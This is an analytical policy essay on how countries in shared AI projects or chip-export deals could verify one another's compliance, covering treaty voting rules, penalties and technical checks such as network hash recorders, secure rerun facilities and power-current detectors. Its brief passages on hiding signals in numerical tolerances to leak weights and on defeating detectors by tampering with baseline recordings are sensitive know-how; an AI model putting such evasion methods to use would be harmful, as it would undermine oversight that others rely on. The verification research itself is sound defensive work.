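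A supplier can respond to a breach by withholding the next shipment. This is a strong threat against a buyer that plans to grow, as G42 does, since chips become outdated quickly and its competitors will keep buying better ones. The threat is much weaker against a single valuable violation, such as a large training run, because cutting off future chips would not delete the finished model. A 10^26 FLOP run on 35,000 GB300s would take 33 days, and in that time officials would have to notice it, agree on what it was and persuade the operator to stop.

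Under the current rule, G42's and Core42's approval expires on 6 April 2027 unless they become American companies or BIS renews it, so Washington has a set date on which it can use its leverage. In EnterpriseAM's *Will G42 become a US company?* (2026), export control specialists said they had never seen such a clause and didn't know whether becoming American meant registering in a US state or selling a majority stake. G42 replied that it already had substantial American ties and would comply with all applicable requirements.

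The rule does not mention an audit. If renewal depended on one, the expiry date would help verify compliance. EnterpriseAM offers three other explanations for the clause: it provides a way out if problems arise, it gives Washington something to bargain with, or it reflects the administration's interest in taking stakes in companies. These are interpretations of the text, since BIS did not comment.

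American ownership would make some checks easier. US law lets investigators with a warrant obtain an American company's data wherever it is held, so they could demand G42's records directly. But G42 sells "sovereign AI" to governments and critical industries, which pay to keep control of their data. Andrew Leber, a political scientist at Tulane University, told EnterpriseAM that becoming American would "fatally compromise" that offer. Customers would probably have similar doubts about a system that reported every workload to Washington.

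The United States also has to weigh withholding chips against its other interests in the UAE. The Emirates have pledged $1.4 trillion of investment, American forces use bases there, and Emirati investors own stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. The July rule cites the UAE's help in the war against Iran. An American president seems unlikely to put all this at risk over a suspicious log file, but would be more likely to do so over a clear case of chips or access reaching the Chinese military.

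### One supplier or several inspectors

A single supplier can act without a vote, unlike Intelsat or the governments behind Urenco. The United States could let G42's approval lapse without asking anyone, which is an advantage when the evidence is secret and only the United States has seen it.

The published terms give the UAE no matching protection, since it has no right to inspect anything in the United States and no guarantee of future chips. The clause about becoming an American company appeared more than two years after Microsoft's investment. Buying API access instead of chips would not have avoided the problem. The National reported that in June 2026 the Commerce Department made Anthropic cut off foreign users of two Claude models.

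Supply conditions would also fail if the supplier were the one cheating. If the suspected government in the three-country example also controlled chip exports, the other two could threaten to leave but not to withhold its hardware, and under a UAE-style arrangement they would have no right to look at its logs. A consortium would need inspection rules that covered the supplier too. It could still keep the supplier's power to stop shipments as a penalty, and its members would agree in advance on what evidence would trigger it.

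### Pax Silica and its November 2026 declaration

The United States has brought the UAE into a wider group called Pax Silica, which aims to secure the supply chains for AI. Helberg and representatives of Japan, Australia, Singapore, South Korea and Israel signed its founding declaration in December 2025, and the UAE joined in January 2026. By the summer of 2026 the group included 24 countries plus the European Union and Taiwan, according to Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*. Bean, who supports the group, notes that critics call it non-binding and unfocused.

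In November 2026 the United States and nine partners, including the UAE, signed the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity. VOA reports that the signatories will work together to stop the theft and smuggling of AI technologies that could pose significant national security risks. They also call for coordinated action against economic coercion and supply disruptions, and for protection of the ports, energy systems and computer networks that the industry needs. VOA's account does not mention inspections, a duty to declare chips or penalties for signatories that take no action.

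The group's nearest thing to verification is Pax Pass, a project Helberg announced in June for members shipping AI supplies through Panama. It would speed up processing for approved shippers and check their cargo. Customs officers could then confirm that a crate contained the declared chips, which would help keep the export records accurate until the chips were unpacked.

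## Proposed charters for a shared AI project

The members of a shared AI project, unlike a single chip supplier, would have to judge one another. Two recent proposals are detailed enough to test. The philosopher William MacAskill has drafted a treaty for a project led by the United States. A group of 29 researchers and policy specialists, including the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio, has argued for a partnership that includes neither the United States nor China.

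### MacAskill's draft treaty

The treaty, written in plain English, is an appendix to Forethought's note *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). MacAskill calls the note a work in progress and expects many of the specifics to be wrong. His proposed project, "Intelsat for AGI", would develop artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people.

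The project would have nine founding members. The United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand already share intelligence, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany are essential to making advanced chips. MacAskill leaves out Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips, to improve the chance that China will join later. Companies, individuals and other countries could buy equity, but only countries would vote.

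| Holder | Equity | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 52% | Yes |
| The other eight founders together | 15% | Yes |
| Countries "in good standing" | 10% | Unclear |
| Later buyers | 23% | Countries only |

Votes are proportional to equity, and a country needs more than 1% of the investment for a seat on the board. If the eight smaller founders split their 15% in proportion to the size of their economies, New Zealand would get about 0.2%, too little for a seat.

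Most decisions need a simple majority, which the United States has on its own. MacAskill accepts this because he doubts the United States would join on worse terms and because it allows quick decisions. Major decisions need two-thirds of the votes. These include choosing the company that develops the AI, setting limits on the model's goals, deploying a model, releasing its weights, amending the treaty and enforcing its rules.

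Members promise not to use more than 10^27 FLOP to train a model unless the project approves and can check that the model is not gaining the ability to automate much of AI research. In return, they get a share of the profits and the right to buy frontier chips, and member countries also get a say in decisions.

A country outside the project is in good standing if it has "verifiably" kept to the same limit and has not attacked a member, for instance by hacking. It gets cheap but restricted API access, trade in AI products, a share of the profits and a promise that nobody will use the project's AI to violate the country's sovereignty. A country that loses good standing loses all of this and any other AI-related trade. The treaty doesn't name an inspector or explain what "verifiably" would require.

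### A partnership without the United States or China

*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) addresses "bridge powers": countries with considerable AI talent, data and chips, but not enough to stay at the frontier alone. It estimates that the United States controls about 75% of the world's AI compute, China 15% and the EU 5%. It also gives a count from October 2025, in which chip clusters held the equivalent of 1,079,000 H100s in the United States, 231,000 in China and 79,000 in the other six G7 countries combined. At the speed and utilisation assumed earlier, a training run of 10^27 FLOP would take 27 days on all the American chips, or a year on all those of the other six G7 countries.

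The paper projects that the most expensive training run will cost $6.6 billion in 2028, up from $0.5 billion in 2025, and that the leading cluster will cost $20.6 billion, up from $3 billion. These projections assume that costs keep growing at their past rates, 2.4 times a year for training runs and 1.9 times for clusters, and the paper warns that they should be treated with caution.

The blueprint's case for pooling starts from the fact that training a model costs the same however many people use it, while the cost of inference rises with the number of users. *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?*, a shorter article about the blueprint, compares training to writing a book and inference to printing copies. Ten countries that want a frontier model could split the cost of one training run, and each could then operate the model at home.

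Buying access or downloading an open model would be cheaper, but the paper rejects both as too risky. A foreign supplier can cut off an API, and an open model's licence may forbid military use. The paper also predicts that governments will stop companies from publishing the weights of their best models once these become dangerous enough. By its count, 87 of the 100 most-cited machine-learning researchers come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China. Some of them may be hard to recruit, since the count includes people such as a Canadian who works in San Francisco and may not want to leave.

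The plan for chips is already behind schedule. It was based on having five European gigafactories, each with at least 100,000 chips, by 2027. The EU didn't open the tender until 30 July 2026, and the first sites will probably start around mid-2028, according to Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026). Private consortia will also keep many of the chip hours for themselves.

The whole effort would cost much more than one training run and one cluster. *The Moonshot* (Leicht, 2026) estimates that a serious attempt would cost roughly $500 billion over four years, including about 3 million chips, salaries high enough to attract researchers from American companies, and $80 billion to maintain voters' support. Leicht admits that these numbers could be far off, but their order of magnitude seems more realistic than the blueprint's figures for staying at the frontier.

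Abecassis and colleagues say much less about rules. They give no voting formula, only the principle that governments should oversee the project while appointed managers run it. They leave the founders to decide whether to license the models, host them centrally for members, publish them, or combine these options. For illustration, they assume licensing, with members sharing the licences perhaps equally or in proportion to their contributions. The memo includes no procedure for checking whether members keep their commitments and no penalties for breaking them.

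One reason may be that this partnership would ask less of its members. They do not promise to stop training their own models, so nobody would have to look for secret training runs. But somebody would still have to check that a member had supplied the chips it promised and had not passed on the weights. The paper also favors federated learning, which would make these checks harder. Each site trains on its own data, shares only its updates to the model and keeps full control of its machines, so the other members would depend on what the site's owner chose to report.

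Brookings suggests firmer terms for a similar coalition focused on robots and industrial AI. Members would have access only while they contributed. Major allocations would need a supermajority, so that no single member could dominate or hold out for a better deal. Members could run national projects and work with American or Chinese firms, but could not divert shared assets. That rule would cover the missing chips in the three-country example, but Brookings does not explain how to detect diversion.

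### Counting the votes against the United States

Suppose the suspected country in the three-country example were the United States and MacAskill's treaty applied. Enforcement is a major decision, so it needs two-thirds of the votes. Everyone else together would have at most 48%, so the United States could block any finding against itself.

It might also be able to find other members guilty without anyone's help, depending on how many votes other countries hold:

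| Who votes | Total votes | US share | Does the US have two-thirds alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founders only | 67 | 77.6% | Yes |
| Founders and countries in good standing | 77 | 67.5% | Yes, just |
| Countries hold all the equity and all of them vote | 100 | 52.0% | No, it needs another 14.7 |

The United States loses its two-thirds of the vote once the total voting equity passes 78 percentage points, because its 52 points are exactly two-thirds of 78. To reach that threshold, other countries would need to buy slightly more than 1 of the 23 points on sale if countries in good standing can vote, or more than 11 if they can't. Equity that companies buy doesn't count toward the total because it carries no votes.

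In its summary of the proposal, Forethought also requires at least two-thirds of the founders, or six of the nine, to agree to major decisions. The United States would then need five partners, and any four founders could block a decision. But the draft treaty omits this condition and requires only two-thirds of the votes. The omission may be a mistake, but under that text the other eight founders' votes could not affect the outcome until outside countries had bought in. Restoring the condition would let the eight block major decisions, but they still could not find the United States in breach.

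The United States may be able to allow an American company's private training run above the limit of 10^27 FLOP without breaching the treaty. Approving such a run is not on the treaty's list of major decisions, and neither is changing the limit, unless that counts as amending the treaty. A simple majority would therefore be enough, and the United States could approve the run by itself, much as it could have approved ground stations by itself under Intelsat's early rules.

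The treaty does not specify whether a two-thirds vote is needed to grant a country good standing or to remove it. The United States can block the vote in either case, which would protect a friendly country that cheats if the vote is needed for removal, or shut out a rival that has done nothing wrong if it is needed to gain good standing.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) openly accepts such vetoes. It proposes a treaty to halt frontier development, with a ban on training runs above 10^24 FLOP. (This is David Abecassis, not the Adrien Abecassis of the blueprint.) The United States and China would run the treaty through a council that acts only by consensus and must approve any inspection that a member demands because it suspects a violation. Either country could therefore refuse to let inspectors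 in. To compensate, the treaty protects each country's own intelligence-gathering, so that neither has to rely on the council to learn what the other is doing. This might work for two superpowers, but New Zealand has no comparable means of watching the United States.

### Taking the decision away from the accused

The simplest remedy is to bar an accused member from voting on its own case. With the United States excluded, the other eight founders would have 15 votes between them and need 10. If they held equal shares, six of the eight would have to agree. Most of them rely on American military protection, so getting six to agree might be difficult even with good evidence.

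Whether the accuser can vote also matters. If the United States accused Germany and only Germany were barred from voting, the United States would have about 80% of the remaining founders' votes.

The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Article IX Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding* lets any member demand an inspection anywhere on another member's territory, and the inspectors may arrive with as little as 12 hours' notice. The inspection goes ahead unless, within 12 hours, three-quarters of all members of the convention's executive council vote to stop it because the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention's scope. Neither the accuser nor the accused can vote. A shared AI project could copy these rules almost unchanged, because nobody has to agree beforehand that the suspicion is correct.

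The convention also separates finding facts from judging them. The inspectors report what they found and how far the country cooperated, and every member receives the report. The council then decides whether anyone broke the rules, and both sides may take part in its review. The Montreal Protocol, which controls chemicals that damage the ozone layer, restricts the countries in a dispute more tightly. Under UNEP's *Annex IV*, a committee of ten countries considers each complaint. The countries involved may argue their case but may not help draft or adopt the committee's recommendations. A meeting of all the parties makes the final decision, and the procedure does not stop the accused country from voting.

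Technical staff without a vote would be well suited to monitoring a FLOP limit. They could report, for example, that 10,000 chips had run undeclared jobs for 23 days in March, and leave the members to decide how to respond. They would have more trouble with MacAskill's other test, whether a model is gaining the ability to automate AI research, because experts would disagree about what counts. Their independence would also depend on their budget, which the United States could cut if a simple majority set it every year.

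Syria's case shows how long such a process can take. In 2020 the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which implements the Chemical Weapons Convention, reported that the Syrian air force had used sarin and chlorine on a village in March 2017. Syria missed a 90-day deadline to declare the weapons, according to SpaceWar, and in April 2021 the members voted to suspend its rights. DW reports the vote as 87 to 15, with 34 abstentions and Syria voting against. The 87 were 64% of the countries taking part, so the motion reached two-thirds only because abstentions did not count. A charter for an AI project should specify in advance whether abstentions count.

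Syria lost the right to vote, stand for election and hold office in the organisation. The Arms Control Association's *States Censure Syria for Chemical Weapons Violations* notes that this was the first such suspension since the organisation began work in 1997. The suspension came four years after the attack and was largely symbolic.

An AI project could act faster by suspending benefits automatically and requiring a vote to restore them, as EuroHPC does with the voting rights of members that do not pay. The trigger should be an event that nobody can dispute, such as a missed declaration, a refused visit or a monitoring device that has stopped sending data. An estimate of training compute would be a poor trigger, because estimates can differ considerably even when made in good faith.

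The rule for restoring benefits would matter just as much. A simple majority rule would let the United States restore its own benefits immediately, whereas a rule requiring the agreement of six of the nine founders would mean it had to persuade five of the countries it had alarmed.

Under Scher and colleagues' proposal, the head of the technical body could tighten the training limits immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days without the council's approval. A thirty-day suspension on similar terms would give inspectors time to investigate while limiting the harm to a member if the alarm proved false.

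Members should also be able to report their own compliance problems. Under the Montreal Protocol, a country that cannot meet its obligations despite its best efforts may explain why in writing. *The New Generation of Environmental Non-Compliance Procedures and the Question of Legitimacy* (2024) says such procedures exist mainly to help countries comply, with suspension as a harsher possibility. If its cooling system really had failed, the suspected country could have reported the failure in the first week and invited its partners to look at the pumps.

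### Benefits as an incentive and a penalty

Many proposals for AI agreements rely on benefits to get countries to comply. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield treats access to advanced chips as a key incentive in all four institutions he considers. One would bar chip exports to any country without a certified system for regulating frontier AI. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) discusses a related proposal in which an international body would certify countries, with trade as the incentive to qualify.

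Suppose that cheating is worth G to a country, that B is the value of the benefits it could lose, and that p is the chance that the other members catch it and then act. The threat gives the country a reason to comply if:

p × B > G

If a member that cheats has a 30% chance of losing $20 billion in benefits, its expected loss is $6 billion, so it gains from cheating only if cheating is worth more than that. Better verification raises the chance of losing the benefits, and more generous sharing raises their value. But if a member can veto its own punishment, its chance of losing them is zero, however good the inspectors are.

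The payments in MacAskill's treaty would be too small to influence most countries. He divides half of the 10% pool equally among countries in good standing and the other half by population. If 190 countries qualified, a country with 1% of the world's people would hold just under 0.08% of the equity. Out of a yearly profit of $100 billion, it would receive about $76 million, or just under a dollar per person. Access to the models and to trade would have to provide most of the incentive.

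As with exported chips, the threat of losing API access weakens once a country's secret training run has succeeded, because the country no longer needs the project's API. It would still stand to lose money it had already put in. Leicht suggests that members commit most of their funding, talent and infrastructure in a form a defector cannot take back. He is mainly worried about the United States luring members away one by one, but a project could also confiscate these contributions if a member cheated.

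The strength of the threat also depends on what a suspended country could use instead. Winter-Levy (2026), in *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*, calls the gap between the best systems and open-source or other cheap alternatives the "frontier premium". A country without access may fall badly behind if the gap is large, but can download something nearly as good if it is small. Brookings points out that Chinese open-weight models near the frontier are already available at very low cost, and a US-led project could not withdraw those.

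The United States, as the largest member, would be the hardest to punish. It would host half of the project's compute and provide 52% of the investment. The other founders could threaten to withhold chipmaking equipment, which MacAskill mentions as a way to press the United States to join, but this would also hurt the Dutch and Japanese companies that sell it. He would therefore protect the founders more directly by putting shut-off switches in the data centres and splitting the encrypted weights among the founders.

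Disagreement among members can also weaken a penalty. Abecassis and colleagues argue that a group of countries with different interests would find it harder than a single state to withhold technology from the rest of the world. This is probably an advantage, as they say, but the same differences would make it harder to withhold technology from a member that cheats.

Governments may also attach conditions unrelated to compliance. The US State Department has said that countries cannot be "trusted partners" in Pax Silica if they substantively engage in initiatives with a competing vision for AI, according to Business Standard's *As US and China form AI blocs, countries increasingly torn between them*. Kazakhstan has joined both Pax Silica and a rival Chinese organisation. In a shared AI project, a country in its position might keep every promise about chips and models and still lose its benefits.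 After a few such cases, other members would have less reason to comply. MacAskill's treaty reduces this risk by listing only two conditions for good standing, but it provides no appeal for a country that loses the vote on other grounds.

### Bureaucracy, leaks and concentrated power

MacAskill concedes that an international project would be more bureaucratic than an American one, and could fall behind competitors or, worse, mishandle a dangerous system. He would therefore let the United States take most decisions by simple majority and hire one or more existing AI companies to do the development. Leicht would keep governments entirely out of the technical work, with a senior official from each country acting as a go-between.

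Brookings compares Airbus, which had a company responsible for delivering aircraft and customers with binding orders, to Gaia-X, a plan for a European data and cloud network that had a standards association and little capital. Gaia-X never produced a competitor to the big American firms. Both ventures involved several countries, so multinational projects are not inevitably slow. But neither had to stop work while members inspected each other's machines, and verification would add delays.

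Adding members would also increase the number of people who could leak the weights. Forethought lists this as a disadvantage compared with a purely American project, but expects government involvement to make security better than at private companies. That seems plausible for one heavily guarded site, but less so for data centres spread across the founding countries, where a thief could target the least secure one. Abecassis and colleagues recognise that frontier developers depend more on trade secrets than on patents, but say little about how a dozen governments would keep those secrets.

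The objection that the project would concentrate power is the hardest to answer. MacAskill wants the project to have a monopoly on developing AGI, at least for a while, so that it can slow down at dangerous moments without a competitor overtaking it. He admits that this would centralise power more than regulated private development would, and might reduce innovation. He replies that the alternative may be control by a single government, and that partners who fear domination will insist on checks.

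That reply depends on the checks. If the founders' condition is missing and the United States can approve training runs alone, the treaty would leave it with most of the power it would have had in a national project, plus its partners' money and their promise not to compete. Applying the six-of-nine rule to training approvals would fix much of this, though it would slow the project somewhat. The United States might refuse, but the other founders would be better off learning that before they signed.

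The blueprint's partnership would not create a monopoly, because American and Chinese companies would carry on as before. But this also means it could not slow them down, and it would add another competitor. The partnership is instead meant to set an example of responsible development and attract researchers who dislike working in secretive companies.

MacAskill has become more hesitant about his proposal since he first wrote it. He now gives more weight to the possibility that AI research will accelerate less dramatically, and that ordinary commercial incentives will lead companies to make their systems safe. Leicht costed his project in detail but doesn't expect it to happen, because governments would have to stake $500 billion on a technology they still regard as speculative.

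## Checking what a declared data centre is running

Suppose the project sends inspectors to the suspected country in the three-country example. They count 100,000 chips, all in their racks and apparently busy with the joint run. The government still blames its cooling system for the missing tenth. To find out what the chips were doing three weeks earlier, the inspectors need records from that time and a way to test whether they are true.

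Cankaya's *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* (2026), a working draft, describes how such a test might work between rival states. Applied to the joint run, it would have six steps:

1. The operator declares the training job.
2. Devices on the data centre's network send the inspector hashes of its traffic while the job runs.
3. The inspector later picks some of these hashes at random.
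4. The operator supplies the matching data to a secure facility.
5. The facility reruns that part of the job and compares the results.
6. The inspector learns whether they matched, and as little else as possible.

The complete system exists only on paper, but researchers have tested some of its parts on small models.

### Recording the run

A useful declaration contains everything someone else would need to repeat the work. *OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026), a scheme for checking outsourced training, requires the customer to publish the starting model, dataset, training rules and technical settings before the job begins. Members of the joint run would already know most of this, since they planned the job together. Confidentiality would matter more for the data centre's other work.

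Cankaya and colleagues would put their recording device on the lines between the data centre and the outside world, just inside the equipment that decrypts incoming traffic, so that everything going in or out passes through it. The device would hash the contents of the traffic. It would also overwrite unused parts of each message's header and release messages on a fixed schedule, to remove the most obvious places to hide signals.

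Two rival governments are unlikely to agree on a processor that both trust, because nobody can reliably prove that a complex chip has no hidden flaw. The design avoids this problem with optical splitters, simple glass parts that send the same light down two fibres. Both sides can examine a splitter because it contains no electronics. The inspector's processor computes the hashes, and a splitter gives the operator a copy of everything that processor sends. The operator also computes the hashes, so it would notice if the processor sent anything extra. The operator's own equipment then retransmits the hashes at a steady pace, and another splitter lets the inspector check that they came out unchanged.

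Some message headers need unpredictable numbers, and whoever chooses them could use them to send signals. Each side's device therefore commits to a number before seeing the other's, and the system combines the two. The result is random as long as at least one side chose honestly.

Hashes can reveal information if each covers too little data. A model's vocabulary has perhaps 200,000 tokens, so an inspector who received a separate hash for every token could hash the whole vocabulary and match each hash to its token. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that a specialised chip could recover meaningful sequences of fewer than about seven tokens within a month. They recommend putting at least ten tokens in each message, or hashing many messages together.

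They expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months, with the parts costing less than the labour. In real use, storage would be the larger expense. For 100,000 chips answering requests at full speed, they estimate that the inspector would keep up to 200 petabytes of hashes a year and the operator up to 1,260 petabytes of original data. Disks for the operator's share would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1% of the cost of such a data centre. These figures are deliberately pessimistic, and hashing larger batches would greatly reduce them.

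The components already exist. Stock exchanges, for example, use similar devices to record trades. But the paper describes its proposal as conceptual. Someone still needs to build a working prototype, and security specialists need to try to defeat it.

Even a perfect device would detect a secret job only indirectly, by catching its results as they left the data centre. Guards and inspectors would have to make sure that the data centre had no other connection to the outside world. Other people or systems would have to rerun the work, decide whether it broke a rule and look for undeclared sites.

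The device also works better for a data centre that answers users' requests than for one that trains models. The suspected country's line to its partners would carry the updates the three sites exchange, so the device could in principle record those. The much larger flow of data among the country's own 100,000 chips would never reach the device. Recording that flow would require taps inside the cluster, and the system overview suggests these taps might have to sample the data at random because there is too much to record in full.

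### Opening a sample in a secure facility

The inspector now picks a moment on 14 March and asks the operator for the data behind that moment's hashes. If the operator can't produce matching data, it fails the check immediately. Otherwise, the data go into a facility inside the data centre whose only outside connections are a few controlled lines.

The facility in Cankaya's draft contains at least three small clusters, one trusted by the operator, one by the inspector and one by a third party. They use hardware and software from different suppliers, so a single flaw is less likely to affect them all. Each cluster receives the same data and performs the same check, and a result leaves the building only if all the clusters produce it. Within each cluster, a simple, closely vetted computer sends faster chips the work but not the operator's claimed answer, so a compromised chip can't just repeat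 it.

Under the general principle Lawfare describes, one side runs an agreed program on its private data, and the other sees only the result, with assurance that the right program ran on the right data. Zero-knowledge proofs, which establish that a computation is correct without revealing its inputs, make this possible without a secure facility. They are still slow. According to the system overview, proving a single pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens took 803 seconds on an A100 chip. Cankaya keeps such proofs as a backup.

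The facility would be an attractive target for spies, because the operator's secrets would pass through machines the inspector had supplied. Putting one in every data centre would keep the data on site but create more places to guard. A few shared facilities would be easier to protect, but operators would have to send their secrets off site.

Rerunning work from a very large training job also takes a long time. Suppose the joint run of 10^27 FLOP consists of 500,000 steps, each of which adjusts the weights once and takes 2 × 10^21 FLOP. A secure facility with 1,000 chips, at the speed assumed earlier, would need about 83 minutes to repeat one step. If a tenth of the steps were false, checking 44 at random would take about two and a half days and have a 99% chance of including at least one false step. If only one step in a thousand were false, a 96% chance would require 3,200 checks, which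 would take six months.

This assumes that the operator saved the state of the training run before every step. Saving it every tenth step would reduce storage to 50,000 states, or at least 50 petabytes for a model with a trillion weights at one byte each. But each check would then repeat ten steps and take about 14 hours. Inspectors might save time by rerunning only the part of a step that one group of chips did.

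### Why the same job gives different numbers

Nobody could check the joint run by training the model again from scratch. As *SciCheck* (2026) explains, two runs of the same procedure from different random starting points end with different weights, and both are valid. A short stretch of training that begins from saved weights and uses the same data in the same order is much easier to repeat, though even then the results may not match exactly.

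Because of rounding, the same numbers can add up to different totals depending on the order in which they are added. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and adding the second 4 gives 1,000 again. If it starts with 4 + 4, it gets 8, and then 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. AI chips do enormous numbers of additions in parallel, and the order depends on the chip model, the software and how many requests the chip is handling at once.

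The differences can be visible to users. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which a model given the same input 1,000 times gave 80 different answers, although it was set to always choose the most likely token.

Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, found that most of this apparent randomness between runs disappears if the operator gives the inspector a record of the chip model, the exact weights, how the work was divided among chips, the software versions and the number of requests processed together. With all of these fixed, repeated runs matched to the last bit, even on different physical chips of the same model. The exceptions came from software that adds numbers in whatever order they arrive.

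Cankaya also wrote a program that imitates the rounding of several NVIDIA chips on ordinary processors. In one test on part of a four-billion-parameter model, it reproduced all 71 million intermediate values exactly. An inspector could therefore check an operator's outputs without owning the same chips. Cankaya estimates that tens to hundreds of processors would be enough to check a useful random sample, whatever the size of the data centre.

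These tests covered only running finished models. Training involves extra calculations, some of which often use the software that adds numbers in an unpredictable order. Cankaya notes that the Chinese developer DeepSeek uses alternatives, but it has not yet been shown that a frontier training run can be repeated exactly.

When an exact match isn't possible, the inspector has to allow a tolerance. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) uses matching hashes to show that nobody altered the recorded data, and a separate comparison of numbers within a tolerance to show that the computation was right. Karvonen and colleagues compared the tokens an operator produced with those the inspector gets from the same model and random seed, and found that more than 98% were identical. With 300 tokens, their method could almost perfectly distinguish a full model from one compressed to four-bit numbers. A member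 that suspected the host of supplying a weaker model under the same name could use a test like this.

A tolerance for small differences also lets an operator hide information in them. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that, in the worst case, 200,000 chips answering requests at full capacity could leak a one-terabyte model in under three days despite statistical checks on their outputs. Exact reruns would prevent most of this leakage, helping to protect the weights as well as verify the work.

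### How well reruns catch false training

Su and colleagues have published some of the most useful measurements for checking training. They ran the same training steps on different chips, measured how far the results of honest runs diverged, and set a limit just above that. An inspector reruns part of the training and rejects it if the new result differs from the reported one by more than this limit.

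They tested this on four models, the largest with four billion parameters, using ten types of chip. The boundary from the first 100 steps wrongly rejected at most 0.433% of the next 3,000 honest steps. When they widened a boundary and reused it with different data, settings or chips, the false rejection rate averaged 0.055% and was at most 1.1%. They also altered 200 of 1,000 stretches in several ways, such as skipping a tenth of the data or using less precise arithmetic. The check caught all 200 each time and rejected none of the honest ones. It added 14.3% to the total computation.

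*ReplayAudit* (2026) reports similar tests on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, in which the checks rejected skipped updates, swapped data and records edited after they were sealed. Both systems were designed for customers who pay a company to adapt an existing model. Frontier training runs are far larger, and a government has more resources for cheating than a contractor trying to save money. Su and colleagues also assume that the operator can lose a deposit, which would hardly deter a country seeking a military advantage.

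An honest country would have about a 17% chance of failing at least one of 44 checks if the false alarm rate were 0.433%, and about a 39% chance if it were 1.1%. A country that had falsified a tenth of its steps would fail four or five of the 44 on average. The project should therefore look at the number of failures and whether they form a pattern, and should not treat a single mismatch as a breach.

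A mismatch also does not show whether the cause was cheating, a wrong software version in the declaration or a hardware fault. Cankaya's draft therefore calls for the two sides to agree in advance on a series of investigations, each requiring the operator to disclose more than the last. If they negotiate these steps only after the first failed check, the operator can dismiss every anomaly as a malfunction.

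### Accounting for the other 10,000 chips

Even if all 44 checks succeed, the suspected country could still be cheating, because rerunning the declared work shows only that the declared work happened. The country may have done its share of the joint run honestly on 90,000 chips while training something else on the other 10,000.

The inspector would therefore add up the chip-hours that the verified work required and compare them with what the data centre could have supplied. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, call this compute accounting. The aim is to show that too few chip-hours remain for a violation. In the three-country example, a tenth of the capacity, about 23 million chip-hours over the 96 days, remains unaccounted for.

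If the country claims that all 100,000 chips worked on the joint run at 36% utilisation, the facility could run a piece of the job on identical chips to see what utilisation is normal. A result of 40% would be suspicious, but a test on 1,000 chips might not reliably predict the utilisation of 100,000. Baker and colleagues list estimating the best achievable utilisation for a given job and cluster as an open research problem.

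If the country instead says that 10,000 chips were idle because of the cooling fault, sensors on their power cables could test that claim. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a sensor around the supply cable of one NVIDIA H200 chip and recorded 23.4 hours of current. He trained a detector only on permitted activity (idling and answering requests) so that it would flag anything else. It flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained hidden training, including training he had disguised in five ways. In a day-long test, it caught all 188 episodes, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

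This is better than the earlier detectors Kimpson cites, which learned from labelled examples of training. They identified training with 97% or 98% accuracy, but detection fell as low as 43% against a disguise that was not in those examples. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought that identifying workloads from power use would probably be difficult against a determined state unless the inspector had temporary access to the code. Kimpson's result is more encouraging, although he used a small model on one chip and did not test an operator who adapted to the detector.

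One false alarm in 8.8 hours would also be far too many for a large data centre. If every chip had the same rate, 10,000 idle chips would produce about 27,000 false alarms a day, though the rate is very uncertain because it is based on one event. Inspectors could ignore isolated alarms and look for thousands of chips that trigger the detector together for hours, as they would during a large training job.

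The detector's accuracy depends on the recordings of permitted work that it learns from. When Kimpson left idling out of these recordings, the detector raised an alarm for 99.97% of the idle time, so the inspector would at least know that something was wrong. Other errors in the recordings made it miss all 188 episodes without raising any alarm on permitted work. Deliberate tampering can have the same effect. Testing the detector on known training is sensible, but Kimpson found that this does not expose every kind of tampering. The inspector therefore needs to supervise the original recording, preferably before anyone has a reason to interfere with it.

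The detector distinguishes training from other activity, but nothing in the experiment suggests that it could distinguish the joint training run from a private one. It would therefore help much more with chips that the country declares idle than with chips that it declares busy.

### Six layers and their readiness

Cable sensors and network devices are two of the six layers of verification that Baker and colleagues propose:

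| Layer | Evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chip | The chip's own record of its work | Unsolved technical problems and possibly untrustworthy suppliers |
| Network taps | Data passing between chips | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware near the chip |
| Sensors and reruns | Power use or similar signals, compared with declared work | Needs secure clusters for analysis |
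| Whistleblowers | What staff choose to report | Depends on how many people know, and how loyal they are |
| Staff interviews | Inconsistencies between accounts | Staff may lie successfully |
| National intelligence | Human sources, intercepted messages and hacking | Others can't easily check it |

Each layer is meant to verify compliance by itself once fully developed. If three layers each had an independent 50% chance of catching a violation, the chance that at least one would catch it would be 87.5%. In practice, the layers would share some weaknesses. For example, network taps and power sensors both depend on the same guards to prevent tampering.

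Baker and colleagues think the layers that rely on people could provide some assurance with little preparation, but they expect that states could get around the chip features and monitoring devices until researchers make substantial progress. Scher and Thiergart similarly think inspectors could start visiting data centres and counting chips immediately, but that the vast majority of the methods they studied would need years of research. One exception is a secure processor, attached to existing chips, that would monitor their activity. They think engineers could design and test a version in less than two years.

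They also favour the simpler restriction of linking a group of, say, 128 chips closely to each other while giving the group a very slow connection to everything else. The group could answer text requests but couldn't efficiently join a large training run. This would be useful for chips that members reserve for running models, but not for chips used in the joint training run.

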